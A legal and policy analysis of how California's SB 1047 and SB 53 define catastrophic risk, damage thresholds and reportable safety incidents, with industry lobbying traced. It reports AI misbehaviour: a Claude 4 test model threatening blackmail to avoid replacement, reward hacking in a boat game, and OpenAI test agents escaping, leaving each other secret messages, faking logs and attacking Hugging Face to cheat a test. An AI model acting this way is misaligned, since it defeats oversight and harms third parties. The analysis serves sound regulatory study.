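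Some of its evidence for the less-established harms was fairly weak. In a classroom exercise at MIT, students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour and got detailed protocols for making them. But the students only got instructions, and producing a pathogen takes laboratory work. Researchers had also altered a drug-design system so that it generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents in six hours. The system was a specialised tool from 2022, far too small for either bill to cover.

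Better evidence came from the developers. Google had disclosed that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks, and that revised versions might reach the critical level within a few months. OpenAI had written in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The committee quoted both statements to argue that developers should publish the thresholds they use. The statements are also the strongest answer in the analysis to the charge that the harms were science fiction, because they show two large developers telling the public that the capabilities behind two of the named harms might be months away.

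### Cyberattacks by a model and cyberattacks with its help

Google's critical level for cyberattacks describes a model that can "significantly assist" with a high-impact attack. SB 53, as signed, doesn't count assistance with a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk.

Every version of SB 1047 covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill as introduced covered attacks that would be significantly harder without the model. The version that passed covered a model "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting" such an attack. The bill's condition about limited human oversight applied to a separate category, crimes by a model, and not to cyberattacks.

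In July 2025, SB 53 also covered assistance, with a line that read "Conduct or assist in a cyberattack". By September the drafters had removed "assist" and put cyberattacks in the same category as crimes by a model. They had also tightened the condition on that category from "limited human intervention" to "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The Emerging Technology Observatory's copy of the bill has the same wording.

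Suppose a man wants to shut down California's power grid. He picks the target, asks a model how to get into the control systems and has it write the malware. He then carries out each step himself, going back to the model whenever something fails. The damage exceeds the threshold in every version of both bills.

The version of SB 1047 that passed would have covered this attack because the model gave precise instructions. If the model had only explained in general terms how power grids work, the cyber category wouldn't have applied. The July version of SB 53 would have covered the attack as assistance. The signed version doesn't, because the man supervised everything and no other category fits. Extortion and theft have the same oversight condition. It would be more natural to say that the man evaded the developer's control than that the model did, though it might be possible to argue that a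 model evades control when it is tricked into ignoring its safety training.

Suppose someone tells a model to take down a power grid, and the model finds a way in and does the rest by itself. Both SB 1047 and the signed SB 53 cover this attack. The case is harder if the person approves each major step without understanding any of them. SB 1047 would still have covered the attack because the model conducted it. Under SB 53, coverage depends on whether the person's approval counts as "meaningful" oversight. A developer could argue that it does because the person was free to stop the attack at any point, while the state could argue that approving code you can't read isn't oversight.

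SB 53 also covers a wider range of cyberattacks than SB 1047. SB 1047's cyber category covered only attacks on critical infrastructure, defined as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in California. SB 53 covers any cyberattack by an unsupervised model. If such a model crippled a retail chain's payment systems, SB 1047's cyber category probably wouldn't have applied, but SB 53 would apply if the losses were large enough.

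The committee partly justified the condition in September. It wrote that models could commit crimes in ways that earlier technologies couldn't, because they could operate with little or no human prompting, which is a reason to single out autonomous attacks. But just before this, it wrote that a large-scale cyberattack had once required a skilled computer scientist, whereas a frontier model could write the code for a virus. This supports covering assistance too. The committee repeated that sentence about cyberattacks from the July analysis, which was written before the drafters removed assistance from the bill.

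SB 53 still covers assistance with weapons, so the drafters did not object to covering assistance in general. There are two possible reasons for treating cyberattacks differently, though the committee gave neither. Much of the help that attackers want is also useful to network defenders. Human hackers were also causing large losses long before frontier models existed, which makes a model's marginal contribution harder to judge.

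The record doesn't show who asked for the change. It was made between 16 July, when the committee's own amendments left the line on cyberattacks unchanged, and 5 September. In September the committee listed "narrowing and refining various definitions" among the steps the drafters had taken to address opposition concerns. It also mentioned that they had folded the definition of dangerous capabilities into that of catastrophic risk, but it didn't mention cyberattacks specifically. CalChamber had asked at the July hearing for both definitions to be narrowed, so industry pressure is a plausible but unproven cause.

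The later letters do little to explain the condition. CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet jointly objected to the revenue threshold, the treatment of companies that modify someone else's model, the whistleblower rules and the penalties. The committee's analysis leaves out parts of their letter, and the parts it includes contain no request about cyberattacks. Anthropic's letter of support, printed in the same analysis, doesn't discuss cyberattacks either. The condition could be a by-product of merging two categories to shorten the text, but that seems less likely because the drafters made the condition stricter at the same time.

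The origin of the phrase "precise instructions" in SB 1047 is equally unclear. The phrase doesn't appear in the committee's June 2024 summary. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists four amended versions after the committee's hearing. Two of them came before Anthropic's July letter, which didn't ask for the phrase.

### How loss of control entered the list

SB 1047 had no category for loss of control, although fear of it was prominent in the debate. The bill addressed the danger mainly by requiring developers to be able to shut down their models. If a model had escaped and done great harm anyway, the harm would have counted under the bill only if the model's conduct matched a named category, usually the one for crimes, or if a court applied the catch-all clause.

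SB 53 named loss of control by July 2025, and the likeliest source is Newsom's working group. In a statement printed in the committee's July analysis, Wiener quoted the group's final report on growing evidence of "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control". The bill's findings named the same three dangers in nearly the same words, and its list had a category for each. The match is distinctive enough to make borrowing probable, but it is not proof, because the bill was older than the final report and an earlier draft of the bill could have contained the idea. The International AI Safety Report, on which the committee also relied, had named loss of control in January.

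Developers did influence the case for the category through their research, which supplied several of the committee's examples. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, once trained a system to play a boat-racing game, and it learned to score more points by driving in circles and crashing into other boats than by finishing the race. In a test that Anthropic ran on Claude 4, the model learned that an engineer who was about to replace it was having an affair. The committee wrote in July that the model "blackmailed the engineer". In September it wrote, without explaining the change, that the model had indicated an intent to blackmail him.

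No developer is on record as having asked for or opposed the loss of control category. In 2024 Anthropic told legislators that it took seriously the possibility of AI systems acting "autonomously in destructive ways", but it didn't ask them to add this to the list. Its 2025 letter of support described catastrophic risks by their casualties and costs, without naming any category. The trade associations raised no objection to loss of control in the printed parts of their September letter. CalChamber's general request in July to narrow the dangerous capabilities might have included it. If so, the request failed on this point, because the category reached the signed law with only one change, from "large developer" to "frontier developer". In the same weeks, however, the drafters relaxed a related requirement, so that companies no longer had to report a loss of control that damaged only property.

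## Harm thresholds, causation and exclusions in the California bills

Drafters can reduce the number of events a statute covers without removing any harm from its list. They can require more damage, require a closer link between the model and the damage, or exclude certain losses from the count. Between July and September 2025, drafters narrowed SB 53 in some of these ways, but they also widened it by halving the number of casualties required.

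### How large the harm must be

The table's figures for SB 1047 come from the bill's enrolled text and a summary by Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog. The July columns come from *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for the 16 July hearing. The last column comes from the committee's 11 September analysis.

| | SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | SB 53, 8 July 2025 | SB 53 with the committee's amendments, 16 July | SB 53 as signed, September 2025 |
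| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | "Mass casualties", with no number | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Damage | At least $500 million | More than $1 billion | Same | Same |
| What counts as damage | No definition | Damage to "rights in money or property" | Damage to or loss of property, "tangible or intangible" | Damage to or loss of property, except lost equity value |
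| How harms add up | For cyberattacks, one attack or a series | "Single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | Same | "Single incident" |
| Link to the model | "Caused or materially enabled" | "Materially contribute" | Same | Same |

The casualty figure in SB 53 fell from 100 to 50. The San Francisco Public Press dated the change to 5 September, but the committee had already printed the new number in July. The outlet also reported that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, had questioned Wiener about the figure of 100 at a hearing, telling him, "That seems like a lot." The pressure for a lower figure therefore probably came from a legislator. Erik Mebust, Wiener's communications director, said of the threshold, "We had to pick a number." No company or association is on record asking for either number.

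The damage threshold doubled from $500 million in the first California bill, a figure Anthropic had accepted in 2024, to $1 billion in the second. No published letter explains the increase. The drafters may have taken the higher figure from New York's RAISE Act, which had just passed both houses of the state's legislature, since the committee wrote that RAISE and the second California bill defined their risks in similar ways.

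SB 53's test is sometimes easier to meet than SB 1047's. SB 1047's weapons category required mass casualties, while SB 53 also covers a weapon that only destroys property. If a model gave expert-level help in building a radiological device that contaminated a port, and the cleanup cost $3 billion but nobody was badly hurt, SB 53 would cover the event. Under SB 1047, the state would have had to rely on the catch-all clause.

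Official summaries can also make SB 53 look narrower than it is. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) describes a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but the bill's definition counts serious injuries too. A chemical release that killed three people and seriously injured 60 would meet the casualty threshold.

### Adding up linked attacks

Suppose an unsupervised model carries out ten linked cyberattacks on power companies, each causing $150 million in damage, for a total of $1.5 billion. SB 1047 would have covered the campaign because it counted the combined damage from a series of attacks on critical infrastructure, and four of the attacks would have been enough to pass its $500 million threshold. The 8 July text of SB 53 would also have covered all ten together, as a scheme or course of conduct.

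Under the signed law, each attack falls $850 million short of the threshold unless the ten count as one incident. If a single piece of malware hit all ten companies overnight, the state would have a good argument that they do. Ten separate break-ins over six months would be much harder to describe as one incident, even if the same model planned them all.

The same applies to casualties. If someone released a nerve agent in five cities with a model's help and killed 25 people in each, the 125 deaths would have met the 8 July test. The signed law covers them only if the five releases are a single incident. However, it does cover an attack that kills 75 people in one place, which would not have met the 8 July test.

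In a joint letter of 12 July, CalChamber and other trade associations had objected to the longer phrase, calling it contradictory to list a single incident alongside a scheme or course of conduct. They said this was "vastly expanding the scope of the bill". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the letter at length but left the phrase unchanged on 16 July. By 5 September, drafters had removed "scheme" and "course of conduct" and kept "single incident".

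The request in the associations' letter matches the wording of SB 53's definition more closely than any other published industry request. The associations objected to particular words, which the drafters then removed. The committee also wrote in September that drafters had narrowed definitions to address opposition concerns. Someone else may have made the same point in private, but the letter alone is a good enough explanation for the change.

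### What else the associations asked for

The same letter suggested that developers' safety plans focus on fewer risks and gave examples of what to leave out. The table compares the signed law with those examples and with the letter's other main requests about the definition.

| Request in the July letter | SB 53 as signed | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop counting a "scheme, or course of conduct" | Removed | Accepted |
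| Unify three overlapping definitions | Two of them merged | Partly accepted |
| Leave out "publicly available data" | Excluded if public in a similar form | Accepted |
| Leave out "nonmaterial contribution" | Excluded where the model worked with other software | Accepted |
| Leave out "federation operation" | Lawful federal activity excluded | Accepted, if the phrase was a slip for "federal operation" |
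| Leave out "cyber threats" | Covered only when the model acts without meaningful supervision | Partly accepted |
| Leave out blackmail and theft by deception | Extortion and theft by false pretense kept | Refused |

"Federation operation" has no obvious meaning in this context, so it seems likely to be a mistake. If it is, industry did ask for the federal exclusion in 2025, and there is less reason to trace the exclusion to Anthropic's 2024 letter.

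The letter also makes it much more likely that industry pressure produced the narrower cyberattack category. The associations complained that existing software could already "assist in a cyberattack" or commit a crime with "limited human intervention", quoting both phrases from the bill. The drafters then removed both phrases. If the associations had already got most of what they wanted, they had no need to raise cyberattacks in their September letter.

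Some of this bargaining took place in person. Mebust told the San Francisco Public Press that Wiener had held discussions with TechNet and that Anthropic had provided technical assistance. He also said that the Governor's office, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics took part in the discussions behind the changes. When the outlet asked who had made individual edits, a spokesperson replied that the office was "unable to answer these questions". Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that companies were raising most of their complaints in Wiener's office and not in public, so the letter probably doesn't list everything they wanted.

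Chamber of Progress also sent a letter in July, but it is much weaker evidence. The group called the definition vague because it covered models "materially likely" to cause harm, a phrase that isn't in the 8 July text. It also objected to a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, which resembles SB 1047's but isn't in that text either. Its objection that the evasion of human control was too abstract to be a legal category does fit the bill, but the drafters kept the category.

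### What someone would have to show

The California Legislature's *SB 1047* addressed models that would "cause or materially enable" a critical harm. After an attack, the state would have had to show that the model did the harm itself or that its help mattered. Helping a terrorist find the missing step in making a nerve agent would have counted as material help, but correcting the spelling in his notes would not.

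The bill didn't settle the harder case of a man who could have found the step alone but would have needed another six months. The developer could argue that the model only saved him time, and the state could answer that the police might have caught him in those six months.

SB 53's causation test is whether the developer's work on a model will "materially contribute" to the harm. A contribution can be one cause among several and needn't be what made the harm possible, so saving someone six months of work probably counts. This test is easier to meet than SB 1047's.

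SB 53 also requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material". A risk is foreseeable, roughly, if a competent developer could have anticipated that kind of harm. It is material if it is large enough to matter, but the definition includes no number. If an attack that would cost $2 billion has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $200,000 a year, which a large developer might call immaterial. For a pandemic that would kill a million people, the same probability means 100 expected deaths a year. A sensible reading would count severity as well as probability, but the developer is the first to judge whether a risk is material.

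SB 53 creates no new liability, so nobody has to prove that a harm meets its definition of catastrophic risk to collect damages. Developers apply the definition when they decide which risks to assess and disclose. The Attorney General might apply it when accusing a developer of misleading the public about a catastrophic risk. An employee who warns of a danger needs reasonable cause to believe that it is "specific and substantial" and results from a catastrophic risk, although the law separately protects reports of broken disclosure rules. In September, CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet complained that these terms were subjective. The terms are subjective, but this also gives developers a lot of discretion over what to assess.

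### Public information and marginal risk

SB 1047 excluded harm from information that was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from other sources. A commenter on *my takes on sb 1047*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, pointed out that a developer could still have been liable for harm from public information that an ordinary person couldn't get.

The July text of SB 53 did not exclude risks from publicly available information. The signed version, in the Emerging Technology Observatory's copy, excludes risks from information that is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. The associations' request about publicly available data is the only published request that matches this exclusion. The drafters could have copied the idea from SB 1047, but they had left it out in July, so something probably prompted them to add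 it later. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the exclusion among the changes made to address opposition concerns and gave no other reason.

SB 1047 and SB 53 differ in how they exclude harm from publicly available information. If a model repeated a complete protocol for growing a dangerous virus from an obscure journal that only virologists would think to check, SB 1047 would probably have covered the resulting harm, since an ordinary person couldn't reasonably have found the protocol. SB 53 probably wouldn't cover it, because the protocol was already public in the same form.

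Suppose nobody has published the protocol, but each of its 30 steps is in a different introductory textbook. Under SB 1047, a developer could have argued that an ordinary person had access to all of the information. That argument is weaker under SB 53, because no public source had the steps in a form close to the model's output.

The argument for excluding public information depends on marginal risk and goes roughly like this:

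1. A law on frontier models should deal with the danger that those models add.
2. A model that repeats what people can already read adds no danger.
3. So the law shouldn't count harm that results from the repeated information.

The working group, the committee and the associations all accepted some form of the first premise, but that premise doesn't settle what a model should be compared with. The working group used a search engine as its example. A developer might prefer to compare its model with a competitor's, because if every company's model gives the same dangerous answer, no single model adds much. SB 53 rules out that argument because it doesn't count other foundation models as public sources. A developer may still be able to get around this by claiming that the information became public when someone posted another model's answer on a website.

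The second premise is more doubtful, because assembling scattered facts can be dangerous even when each fact is harmless and easy to find. Someone building the protocol from 30 textbooks has to know which textbooks matter, notice their mistakes and put the steps in the right order, which is a large part of what an expert does. The committee made much the same point when it compared a search engine with a frontier model. Even repeating published information exactly can add some danger if it reaches people who would never have searched for it.

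SB 53's phrase about similar form is a reasonable answer to the problem of assembly, but it fits documents better than conversations. A user might send a model photographs of a failed experiment every day for a month and ask what went wrong. Each reply might match a sentence in some textbook, so a court that considered the replies separately could apply the exclusion to all of them. Taken together, though, the replies amount to private tutoring, which no public source offers. Considering them together fits the law's purpose better, since SB 53's weapons category is about expert-level assistance.

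The associations wanted to take the idea of marginal risk further. They argued that people can already use computers and the internet for ransomware attacks that kill people or cost a great deal of money, so the definition covered existing risks and not the unique risks of advanced models. The same reasoning would remove chemical weapons from the list, because terrorists made them before frontier models existed. The test should be whether a model makes a harm much more likely or much worse, which can be true of harms that already existed.

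The marginal risk argument doesn't explain the timing of the exclusion very well. In July, when the bill had no exclusion for public information, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had already presented the definition as an application of the working group's advice. The associations quoted the same advice in their letter and said the bill failed to follow it. The working group provided the argument, but pressure from the associations better explains the new clause.

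### Harm done with other software

SB 53 also excludes harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". SB 1047 had a similar exclusion, and the July text of SB 53 had none. The associations had asked to leave out nonmaterial contributions. The committee gave examples of exemptions added for the bill's opponents, but it didn't mention this exclusion among them or explain why it was added.

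The exclusion probably changes very little, because SB 53's definition already requires the model to contribute materially to the damage. Suppose a gang's hacking program does $2 billion of damage, and the gang used a model only to translate the ransom note. The translation didn't materially contribute to the damage, so the exclusion applies, but SB 53 wouldn't have covered the attack anyway. If the model had found the security flaw that the program used, it would have contributed materially and the exclusion wouldn't apply. The attack might still fall outside the definition because the gang supervised it.

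Developers may still value the clause because other companies build so many products around developers' models. Without it, a developer would have to argue that its model isn't to blame for everything a larger system does.

### Lost share value

SB 53 excludes lost equity value from the damage it counts, but SB 1047 had no such exclusion. Suppose an unsupervised model breaks into a company's network, causing $200 million in repair costs and a $2 billion fall in the value of the company's shares. The total loss is more than twice SB 53's threshold, but SB 53 doesn't cover the breach because only the repair costs count. SB 1047 didn't specify whether a fall in share prices was damage, so the state could have argued that the breach passed that bill's $500 million threshold, provided that the network was critical infrastructure.

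There are good reasons to exclude lost share value. A company worth $100 billion loses $1 billion in market value when its shares fall by 1 percent, which can happen on an ordinary day. Shares also fall partly because investors expect the company to pay for repairs, so adding the fall in value to the repair costs counts some of the loss twice. The best argument against the exclusion is that a lower share price can reflect real losses that repair costs leave out, such as lost customers. Some of those losses may not count as property damage either, in which case they are not counted under SB 53 at all.

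It isn't clear who asked for the equity exclusion. The published parts of the associations' two letters don't mention equity. In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the change both as an exemption added to address opposition concerns and as an amendment that "clarifies" the meaning of property. Both descriptions may be right. In July the committee had defined property to include intangible property, which covers shares. Opponents may well have noticed that this definition could extend to stock market losses and asked for a correction. If so, the exclusion mostly undid a side effect of the committee's own amendment.

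The California Legislature's *California § 1107.2* (2025) applies the same rule in the whistleblower chapter of the Labor Code, so an employee who warns only that a model could wipe out shareholders' investments is not warning of a catastrophic risk.

### Company size

The 8 July text applied to any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue. On 16 July the committee added a revenue requirement of $100 million to spare startups, citing a figure from Anthropic's transparency proposal of nine days earlier. Legislators later raised it to $500 million, which according to Transformer exempted all but the largest developers, such as Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Smaller companies that pass the computing threshold still have to report incidents and publish basic information about their models. The trade associations argued in both July and September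 that the law should depend on a model's risk and not on its developer's size, because small developers can build dangerous models too, and they gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. The argument is reasonable, and the working group had also made it, but it suited associations whose largest members would have to comply while smaller rivals didn't. They had some success in arguing that the bill shouldn't cover every large foundation model, since the drafters removed models below the computing threshold. The committee counted the higher revenue figure as a concession to the bill's opponents, but these associations complained about it in their next letter, so the request presumably came from someone else.

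## Reportable incidents and OpenAI's 2026 request for wider coverage

SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks before any harm occurs. A separate definition, "critical safety incident", determines which events a developer must report to the state afterwards. Suppose a large developer thinks there is a real chance that its new model, left unsupervised, will carry out a cyberattack costing $2 billion. The developer must assess that risk and publish a summary even if no attack happens. If the model later carries out an attack that causes $20 million in damage, the developer must report it only if it fits one of four kinds of critical safety incident.

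Every frontier developer must report these incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The report can be short. It gives the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a plain statement of what happened and whether the model was being used internally. The public can't obtain these reports under the state's public records law, but from 2027 the office must send anonymised summaries to the legislature.

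The definition also affects whistleblowers, because SB 53 protects only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A narrower definition may therefore leave fewer employees protected.

### How drafters narrowed the definition

The table compares the two versions of the definition that appear in analyses by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A model's *weights* are the numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model.

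| Kind of incident | SB 53, 8 July 2025 | SB 53 as signed, September 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Any unauthorised access, modification or removal | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophe | Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises | Same |
| Loss of control | Only if it causes death, bodily injury or damage to "rights in money or property" | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
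| Deception | A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | Same, but only if this shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

Drafters limited reportable incidents involving model weights or loss of control to those that physically harm someone. A single injury, such as a broken arm, is enough, which is far below the 50 casualties in the definition of catastrophic risk. But a loss of control that costs a company $900 million and injures nobody is no longer reportable on that ground. Deception is the only kind of incident that is reportable without any harm.

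The change matters most for stolen weights, because the theft itself injures nobody. In San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025), Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, explained that someone with full control of a model can train away its safeguards. If a gang stole a model's weights in March, removed the safeguards by May and injured someone in an attack in October, the July text would have required a report in March. Under the signed law, the duty to report the theft would begin in October at the earliest, and in practice only if the developer learned that the gang had used its model.

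The narrower definition also weakens the 24-hour rule, which applies only to critical safety incidents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave the example of a developer that discovers its model helped to develop a bioweapon and would have to alert the authorities immediately. If nobody has released the weapon yet, it isn't clear that this fits any of the four kinds of incident, because nobody has been hurt and the model may not have deceived its developer. The committee also wrote that the reporting system was meant to catch potential harms before they became catastrophes, which is hard to do if developers can wait until someone is injured before reporting.

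There was a reasonable case for narrowing the July text, though. It would have covered an employee who opened a file of weights without permission, and perhaps a model that hid a trivial mistake from its developer's monitoring software. An office that gets hundreds of such reports could easily miss a serious one.

California's drafters could have solved this problem by requiring reports of events that showed a catastrophe had become more likely, even if no one was injured. SB 53 does this for deception. New York's RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in 2025, did it more generally, covering incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", including the theft of a model. The wording is close enough to SB 53's deception clause that California's drafters may have borrowed the idea.

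CalChamber had asked for a narrower definition at the July 2025 hearing, without proposing any wording. The trade associations' published complaints about incident reporting mostly concerned the deadline. They said that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days and wanted more flexibility for investigations. They also wanted companies to have 60 days to correct any violation before the state could impose a penalty. None of this explains why drafters excluded stolen weights that hadn't yet hurt anyone from the definition.

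Better evidence comes from the committee, which listed the change among those made to address opposition concerns and described it as limiting certain incidents to those that "actually result in harm". CalChamber's request therefore counts as accepted, and industry pressure is the most likely cause of the change. The record doesn't show who proposed injury as the test.

### The Hugging Face attack

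In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that work towards a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the agents exploited a software flaw to reach the internet, left each other secret messages on a message board and faked parts of their activity logs. In July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for people to download. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. They were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on the test (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

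The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico's reporting, stated that the attack did not trigger SB 53. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, had already told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He was probably right about the criteria covering model weights, catastrophe and loss of control, but it is much less clear that he was right about the one covering deception.

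The provision on weights doesn't apply, because the attack injured nobody. Mission Local also doesn't report that anyone stole or altered an OpenAI model's weights.

The attack resembles the conduct that SB 53 treats as catastrophic, because agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful supervision and evaded their developer's control. But a catastrophic risk would have materialised only if the attack had passed SB 53's threshold for casualties or damage, and the press accounts describe nothing close to that.

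The incident was also a loss of control in any ordinary sense. The signed law doesn't count it as one because nobody was hurt, but the July 2025 text might well have, because it included damage to "rights in money or property" and set no minimum amount. Hugging Face presumably had to pay for an investigation and repairs, though OpenAI could have argued that such costs aren't damage to property rights. Drafters removed the property wording in September 2025, which is probably why the law doesn't cover the incident as a loss of control.

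The deception provision requires no injury, and faking activity logs is a fairly clear example of deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring. SB 53 exempts only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", which in context means deception of the developer. A hacking test is designed to find out whether a model can break into its assigned targets. Even if OpenAI argues that everything happened during an evaluation, the exemption shouldn't apply unless the company also designed the test to get agents to falsify their records.

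The harder question is whether the deception showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI could argue that the agents were only pursuing a better test score and did limited damage, and that the attack revealed an existing danger without adding to it. The state could answer that under SB 53 the deception only has to demonstrate increased risk, not create it. When hundreds of agents attack a company together and hide what they are doing, a far more destructive attack looks more likely. The state's argument seems stronger, because a deceptive act rarely creates a catastrophic risk by itself, and a provision that required it to would cover almost nothing.

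Snow's statement doesn't settle this. He made it before METR, an AI research nonprofit, published its account of the agents' behaviour in late August. A spokesperson for his office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it doesn't address deception. Attorney General Rob Bonta, who enforces SB 53, has announced an investigation into the attack, so he may take a different view.

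In this case, the public learned more from OpenAI's own disclosures than a confidential report to the state would have revealed. But OpenAI also set the limits of the outside investigation. Mission Local reported that investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities as early as May, and that they agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked. Voluntary disclosure can also miss incidents entirely. According to Mission Local, Reuters linked OpenAI in September to agents that had hijacked a German website in May, an incident that OpenAI hadn't disclosed and SB 53 didn't cover.

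Senator Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack, citing the bill's "multiple state pathways". The attack caused far too little damage to count as a critical harm under that bill, so his claim presumably relies on the bill's incident reporting and audit rules.

### What OpenAI asked for

In a LinkedIn post on 21 August 2026, OpenAI's global affairs team asked for changes to SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the main passages. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development to stop models from getting around a developer's internal controls.

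On 9 September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, published a longer statement, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). It described another request that OpenAI had made in California. OpenAI wanted developers to have to give "prompt written notice" to an organisation if a model in development or evaluation got past the organisation's security without permission and materially affected its systems or confidential information.

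The more important proposal in OpenAI's August request was to extend SB 53 to a new kind of harm, a break-in that hurts nobody physically. The Next Web presented the request as an attempt to cover models still in training, but SB 53 already applies to models that a developer hasn't released. Large developers must assess risks from internal use, and their incident reports must state whether internal use was involved. A model early in its training may fall outside the law because it hasn't yet passed 10^26 operations. But the state could have required a report of the Hugging Face attack as a loss of control if it had injured someone, even though OpenAI was still testing the agents.

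In August, OpenAI also described conduct that both bypassed a third party's security and compromised its confidential information, whereas in September it was enough for a model to alter or destroy protected systems. If an agent broke into a shop's website and replaced the home page without reading any private data, the September wording would entitle the shop to notice, but the August wording might not cover the event. Neither wording would cover an agent that escaped its test environment and faked its logs but attacked no other organisation. OpenAI's proposed security requirements might prevent such an escape, but the developer would have to report one only if the existing deception provision applied.

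In its published wording, OpenAI asked California to make developers watch for break-ins and tell the victims. It didn't ask the state to require reports of those break-ins or to widen the definition of a critical safety incident. Lehane supported federal reporting of other serious incidents and said OpenAI was still working out which ones to include. Even if California had adopted everything OpenAI described, developers wouldn't have had to tell the state about stolen weights until someone was hurt.

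Even so, OpenAI was asking legislators to widen the law, while the trade associations had spent 2025 asking them to narrow it. The request was a change for OpenAI, which a year earlier had asked Newsom for deemed compliance. Hugging Face's chief executive had also called, on 3 August, for a rule requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents, according to The Next Web.

### Whether the request would burden competitors

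Some critics thought OpenAI would benefit commercially from the rules it proposed. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which specialises in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the rules would push costs onto smaller developers and could create a "moat" around established companies. OpenAI had said that its own new safeguards took substantial engineering work and delayed its research. It had warned in its 2025 letter to Governor Newsom that large firms can absorb compliance costs that "early-stage teams often cannot". Kimura conceded that the protections might be necessary even if they also benefited OpenAI.

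His argument is fairly weak if the new duties apply only to large frontier developers. The San Francisco Public Press counted five companies above SB 53's revenue and computing thresholds, which were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, and none of them is a struggling startup. Lehane also wrote that frontier safety rules should apply to a handful of well-resourced laboratories and not to small developers. The argument is stronger if legislators apply the duties to every frontier developer, as they did with incident reporting, or lower the thresholds later. Kimura was partly warning about rules that might eventually reach more companies.

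OpenAI could still gain an advantage over its large rivals. It had already paid for much of the monitoring it wanted the law to require, so the rule would cost it less than it would cost a competitor that had done nothing. Almost any rule based on what one company already does gives that company a similar advantage, so this is a poor reason to reject the rule if the monitoring works, though it is a good reason to check that it does.

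Others questioned OpenAI's sincerity. According to The Next Web, Pranav Dixit of Business Insider argued that the company got to advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, found OpenAI's claim to support SB 53 "a little funny", since the company had backed the law only after Newsom signed it. But he welcomed the request, because many policymakers were still surprised that a model could be dangerous before release.

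The timing gives the sceptics some support. OpenAI published its request ten days before the end of the legislative session, when there was little chance of an amendment and so little risk in asking for one. But the attack had happened only the month before, so it had little time to ask earlier. By 9 September, OpenAI had also said that it had expanded its monitoring of models in training and evaluation without waiting for a law, which is some evidence that its request was sincere.

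### What California did next

The legislative session ended on 31 August, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, and the amendment had evidently not passed. On 18 September, Newsom signed an order to study such an amendment. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), he referred to AI agents that had worked "at times independently and at times collectively" to defeat companies' security protocols. One proposal to be studied would add "loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack" to the definition of critical safety incident, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*.

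This proposal goes further than OpenAI's published request. It would change the definition that determines what developers report to the state. Depending on its wording, it could also cover an agent that escapes and damages only its own developer's systems, where there is no third party to notify.

State officials and outside experts have until 16 November 2026 to recommend changes, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. The legislature would then have to change the statute. Newsom leaves office in January, but on 30 September he left open the possibility of calling a special session on AI, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*.

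A spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law's annual review wouldn't have fixed this problem, though, because it doesn't cover the definitions of critical safety incident or catastrophic risk.

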